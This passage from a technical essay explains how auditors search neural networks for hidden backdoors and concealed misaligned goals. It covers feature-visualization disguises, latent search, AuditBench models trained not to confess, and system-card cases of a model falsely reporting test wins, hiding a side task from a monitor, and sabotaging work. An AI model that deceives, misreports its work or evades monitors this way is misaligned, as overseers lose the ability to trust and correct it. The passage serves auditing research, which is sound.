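Several methods of disguising feature visualizations depend on knowing how the auditor will search. Gradient Slingshots reshapes the region that a search from random noise will cross, and silent units switch on only above a certain activation. An auditor can start some searches from photographs, stop others at a moderate activation, and drop the penalty on high-frequency noise in the rest. The evader then has to prepare for all of these searches, which probably means changing more of the network's behaviour and losing more accuracy.

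This takes more computing time. With ten starting points and three sets of constraints, auditing a classifier with 100 classes takes 3,000 searches instead of 100. More searches also mean more false alarms. If each of 30 searches has an independent 1 per cent chance of turning up something suspicious in a clean model, about 26 per cent of clean models will fail the audit. To compensate, the auditor has to demand stronger evidence from each search, which makes weak backdoors easier to miss.

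Varying the optimization settings does little against the fooling circuit, because its classifier recognized synthetic images under quite different settings. It also fails, as do restarts and smoothing, when the trigger is so exact that no search gets close to it.

### Methods the developer has not seen

An auditor can keep a method secret, including the fact that it exists, so that the developer can't train against it. This counters both adaptive attacks and companies that keep retraining until a model passes. In the earlier example of such a company, one in six of the models that finally passed still had the harmful behaviour. Among 600 of these models, 100 would be bad and 500 good. If a new test catches 90 per cent of the bad models and clears 90 per cent of the good ones, 10 bad models and 450 good ones pass, and the share that is bad falls from 17 to 2.2 per cent. This assumes that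 whatever hid the behaviour from the old test did not also hide it from the new one.

The main drawback is that a held-out method becomes less informative with repeated use. If the company learns that its model failed and retrains it, the company has begun selecting for models that pass the new method too, even if the auditor reveals only the verdict. Secrecy also keeps other researchers from checking the method, and a developer whose model fails could fairly ask to see the evidence.

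The methods should also fail for different reasons. Suppose the auditor runs a second test with the same 90 per cent rates on the 820 models that passed the first. If its errors are independent of the first test's, one bad model and 729 good ones pass both, and the chance that a passing model is bad falls to 0.14 per cent. If it misses the same ten bad models, the chance is 1.4 per cent, slightly worse than after one test. Neural Cleanse and TABOR are a poor pair because narrowed triggers defeated both, so it is better to pair a trigger search with weight analysis.

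Audits of language models have a similar problem, because developers often use one model to judge another. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique of one of Anthropic's safety reports, objects that the evaluators were largely from the same model family as the tested model, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions.

### Comparing the model with an earlier version

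If the auditor has the model as it was before its last round of training, they can run the same search on both versions. If the search produces a wolf spider for a unit in the earlier version and a Dalmatian in the later one, while the unit responds to nearly the same photographs in both, someone has almost certainly tampered with it. The comparison works well against disguises added by fine-tuning, and it also exposes parts added to the model.

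Auditors can compare the activations of language models in the same way. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for audits of language models, describes a 2025 study by Minder and colleagues in which an AI agent compared a model's activations before and after fine-tuning. It identified the subject of the fine-tuning much more accurately than agents that could only send prompts. But narrow fine-tuning changes a small, readable part of a model's representations. A behaviour that developed slowly over a long and varied training run might leave a fainter trace.

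The comparison is useless if the earlier version already had the behaviour. It also requires the developer to hand over a second set of valuable weights, and the auditor must verify that they came from the earlier version. A developer could help by depositing a hash of each saved version with a third party during training.

### Searching inside the network

A search can also skip the input. Call the early layers of the network g and the later layers h, so that the network's answer to an input x is h(g(x)). A latent search leaves x as it is and looks for a small change δ to the activations in between:

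find δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε such that h(g(x) + δ) produces the suspect output

Searching over the network's internal activations instead of its inputs could get around a cryptographic lock. No practical search can find the secret input, but after the network checks for it, the result has to reach later layers, perhaps through a unit that is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. An auditor who searches at that point only has to push that unit from 0 to 1. The same method works when the trigger is narrow or when gradients vanish in the early layers.

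Developers can also use latent search in training. Latent adversarial training adjusts the weights θ to minimize the loss under the worst small change to the activations:

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(h(g(x) + δ), y) ]

Here y is the correct answer. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024) found that latent adversarial training can make image and language models more robust to failures even when developers have no example of an input that causes them. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) describes a targeted version, which aims the changes at a particular harmful behaviour. The 2024 study also found cases where training for robustness made a model more vulnerable to new kinds of failure. A developer who trains against a latent search can no longer use that search as an independent test,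 for the same reason that one-step adversarial training made the one-step search unreliable.

False alarms are the biggest drawback. A large enough δ can probably make an honest language model output almost anything, because its later layers can produce any text. The auditor therefore has to consider the size of the change, as Neural Cleanse does, and needs clean models to know what size is normal.

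A latent search also has to start at the right layer. If it starts before the check, it faces the same obstacle as an input search, so the auditor may have to try every layer. A designer could respond by putting the check near the output or spreading its result over many units. A latent search would have nothing to find in the Fourier-feature backdoor, because that network has no separate check.

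### Switching units off

In a causal test, the auditor changes a unit's activation and observes how the network's answers change. If the unit's optimized picture shows a doughnut, but the network stops recognizing feathers when the auditor sets the unit to zero, the picture is false. The test uses ordinary photographs, so neither the fooling circuit nor Gradient Slingshots can interfere with it. It also shows what the network uses the unit for, whereas comparing the picture with the natural images that most activate the unit shows only what activates it.

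Testing each of 512 units on 50,000 photographs takes 25.6 million classifications per layer, which is a lot of computation but feasible for a small network. Redundancy is a harder problem. If either of two units can do the job alone, switching off just one changes nothing, so an auditor would have to test pairs, and the same layer has 130,816 of them. Grond, the backdoor that spreads its effect over many neurons, would be difficult to catch this way.

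The auditor also needs an input on which the behaviour appears. A unit that responds only to a backdoor's trigger is inactive on clean photographs, so switching it off won't change the model's output on them. Causal tests are therefore better for checking an explanation than for finding a behaviour that nobody suspects.

### Audits that combine several tools

In an auditing game, one group hides a behaviour in a model and others try to find it without being told what it is. In a well-known 2025 game, Marks and colleagues gave a language model the objective of exploiting flaws in the process that scored its answers, and trained it to conceal that objective. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the four teams found the objective. In another 2025 game, run by Taylor and colleagues, black-box access was not enough to identify models that were deliberately underperforming.

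Four teams are too few to estimate a detection rate, and people who know the answer cannot play the auditing game again. Researchers at Anthropic therefore built AI agents to take the auditors' place, as *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025) describes. One agent with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools solved the game 13 per cent of the time. Another held hundreds of probing conversations at once and found seven of ten planted behaviours.

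A newer tool translates a model's activations into English. AI Beat (2026) reports that auditors equipped with it found a hidden motivation in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts, compared with under 3 per cent for other interpretability methods. Even so, a clean result from such an audit would mean little. If the audit catches 15 per cent of bad models and clears 90 per cent of good ones, a model with a 10 per cent chance of being bad before the audit still has a 9.5 per cent chance after passing.

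AuditBench tests the tools on a larger scale. Sheshadri and colleagues trained versions of Llama 3.3, an open language model with 70 billion parameters, to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. For each behaviour, they trained some models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 invented documents that described it.

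When asked about their planted behaviour, models trained on conversations at first confessed on about 9 per cent of test prompts, and those trained on documents on about 51 per cent. The researchers then trained every model not to confess, using either a milder or a stronger method. Sheshadri and colleagues report in a summary of the work that the stronger method reduced the rates to about 1 and 2 per cent respectively. Combining the two ways of planting a behaviour with the two ways of training against confession gave four versions of each behaviour, or 56 models in all.

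The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended by making ten guesses, and the audit counted as a success if any guess was right. These are the average success rates for some of the sets:

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| Batches of generated texts for the model to continue | 58.0 |
| Batches of generated conversations in which the model writes the user's part | 53.2 |
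| Batches of generated openings that the model's answer must begin with | 51.6 |
| Nothing | 35.5 |
| The same three methods, with the agent writing its own prompts | 34.5–35.0 |
| Summaries of test conversations held by another program, Petri | 30.9 |
| A change to the activations that pushes the model towards honesty | 22.3 |

None of the 13 sets included a gradient search for inputs, so these results don't show whether input optimization would have helped. In the three best tools, a second language model searches more loosely for revealing inputs by writing 20 or 100 prompts at a time, and the agent can give it hints about what to try next. Misleading gradients can't affect this search, and its prompts look far more natural than GCG's strings. But it would almost never produce an exact trigger by chance.

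An auditor can sometimes get the model to reveal a trigger. One group of models gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. The basic agent rarely noticed this, and none of the tools that read or change activations helped. When the agent had the model write the user's messages, the invented users kept mentioning that they worked at Anthropic. With this clue, the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. Microsoft's scanner exploits a similar leak from the training data.

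Tools that look inside the model had mixed results. On the easiest group of models, which were trained on documents and silenced by the milder method, five such tools raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. A sparse autoencoder helped the agent find a bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs, up from 1, but writing many prompts raised this to 15. On models silenced by the stronger method, the five tools did slightly worse on average than chat alone. Pushing models towards honesty was harmful, partly because they reported faults they did not have, which gave the agent false leads.

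Across all the tools, the agent succeeded 51.3 per cent of the time on the easiest group of models. It succeeded 22.2 per cent of the time on the hardest group, which was trained on conversations and silenced by the stronger method, and there no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Suppose a similar audit cleared 90 per cent of good models. A pass would then lower the chance that a model is bad from 10 per cent to 5.7 per cent if bad models were like the easiest group, but only to 8.8 per cent if they were like the hardest. The 90 per cent is a guess, because AuditBench has no clean models to audit. Its agent must also make ten guesses about every model, so it would wrongly flag a clean one.

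The benchmark also roughly tests whether methods left out of the training still work afterwards. The training against confession used prompts and forced openings but not plain text continuation. On models trained on documents, the tool that generates texts to continue did nearly as well after the stronger training (82.6 per cent) as after the milder (86.6). On models trained on conversations, its advantage mostly disappeared under the stronger training. The tools that examine the model's internals also lost their advantage, though they had not been part of the training either. Leaving a method out of training evidently doesn't guarantee that it will keep working.

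Some of these failures come from how the agent used its tools. In two thirds of the runs where it could ask for text continuations, it never did. On a model that cheats on programming tests, the sparse autoencoder pointed to competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about code. A more capable agent, or a person, might get more out of the same tools. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that their models may be easier to audit than ones whose faults arose gradually, because narrow training instilled each behaviour.

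### What one developer does before release

Anthropic publishes a safety report, called a system card, with each major model. Its 2026 cards use interpretability regularly, but mostly to read what a model represents while it handles a conversation or a task. The September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes an AI investigator that goes through transcripts already flagged as concerning by monitoring and looks for places where the model's activations suggest something the model did not write.

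The investigator reads the activations with a natural language autoencoder, which translates them into English. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), one copy of the model describes an activation in words, a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from the description, and training rewards the pair when the rebuilt version is close to the original. This training doesn't reward descriptions for being true, so the researchers checked their findings in other ways, such as varying the prompt.

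In one of the card's examples, the model rewrote a computer game and reported that the new version "wins decisively" in test runs that it had never done. The translated activations described the passage as made up. In other cases, the model seemed to believe it was being tested but didn't mention it. Anthropic concluded that none of the patterns pointed to a significant misalignment problem. But all the activations came from an early snapshot, so the result is weaker evidence about anything later training changed.

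This analysis does not use optimized inputs, so a model that had learned to give false responses to a synthetic search would not evade it by doing so. But the method can only examine existing transcripts, so it cannot find a behaviour whose trigger no test or user has ever supplied.

The card does describe a search over prompts, but in a different kind of test. Anthropic asked the model to complete a harmful side task without alerting a monitor, and used an automated procedure to find the instructions that made it stealthiest. The model succeeded about 25 per cent of the time when the monitor had no access to its reasoning and 16 to 17 per cent when it did. This measures how well the model can hide when told to, which helps in judging how far to trust the other tests, but it doesn't search for behaviour the model is already hiding.

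The audit of Claude Mythos Preview, in April, relied on sparse autoencoders. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of the model's system card, the auditors used gradients to find the features that most affected the model's behaviour. They computed these gradients on a fixed input, without searching over inputs. Another summary, *Section 4a*, says that a 24-hour round of tests before employees began using the model found no sign of coherent misaligned goals, but missed the most concerning behaviours, which emerged only later.

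Anthropic has tested a lighter version of its audit on models it knew to be bad. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage work at the company and added two harmless versions. Petri produced about 2,100 test conversations per model. A researcher who did not know which model was which had two hours to review the results and identified all five correctly. Petri's own reports and scores clearly exposed only one of the three saboteurs, because averaging over thousands of conversations hid the incriminating ones.

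Catching three saboteurs out of three is weak evidence of a high detection rate, because an audit that catches only 37 per cent of saboteurs would still catch three in a row about one time in 20. Treutlein and colleagues also stress that the saboteurs were not trained to hide, so the result is a detection rate for models that do not resist. They propose repeating the test with models that conceal their aims or recognize audits.

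Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives four reasons for thinking it very unlikely that the company's models have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. One is the alignment assessment. The other three are experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad models, and the way the company trained these models. Those three affect the chance that a model is bad before anyone tests it, which the calculation at the start of this section put at 10 per cent. If they justify starting at 1 per cent instead, the chance that a model is bad after it passes is about 0.1 per cent when the test works and 1 per cent when the model can evade it.
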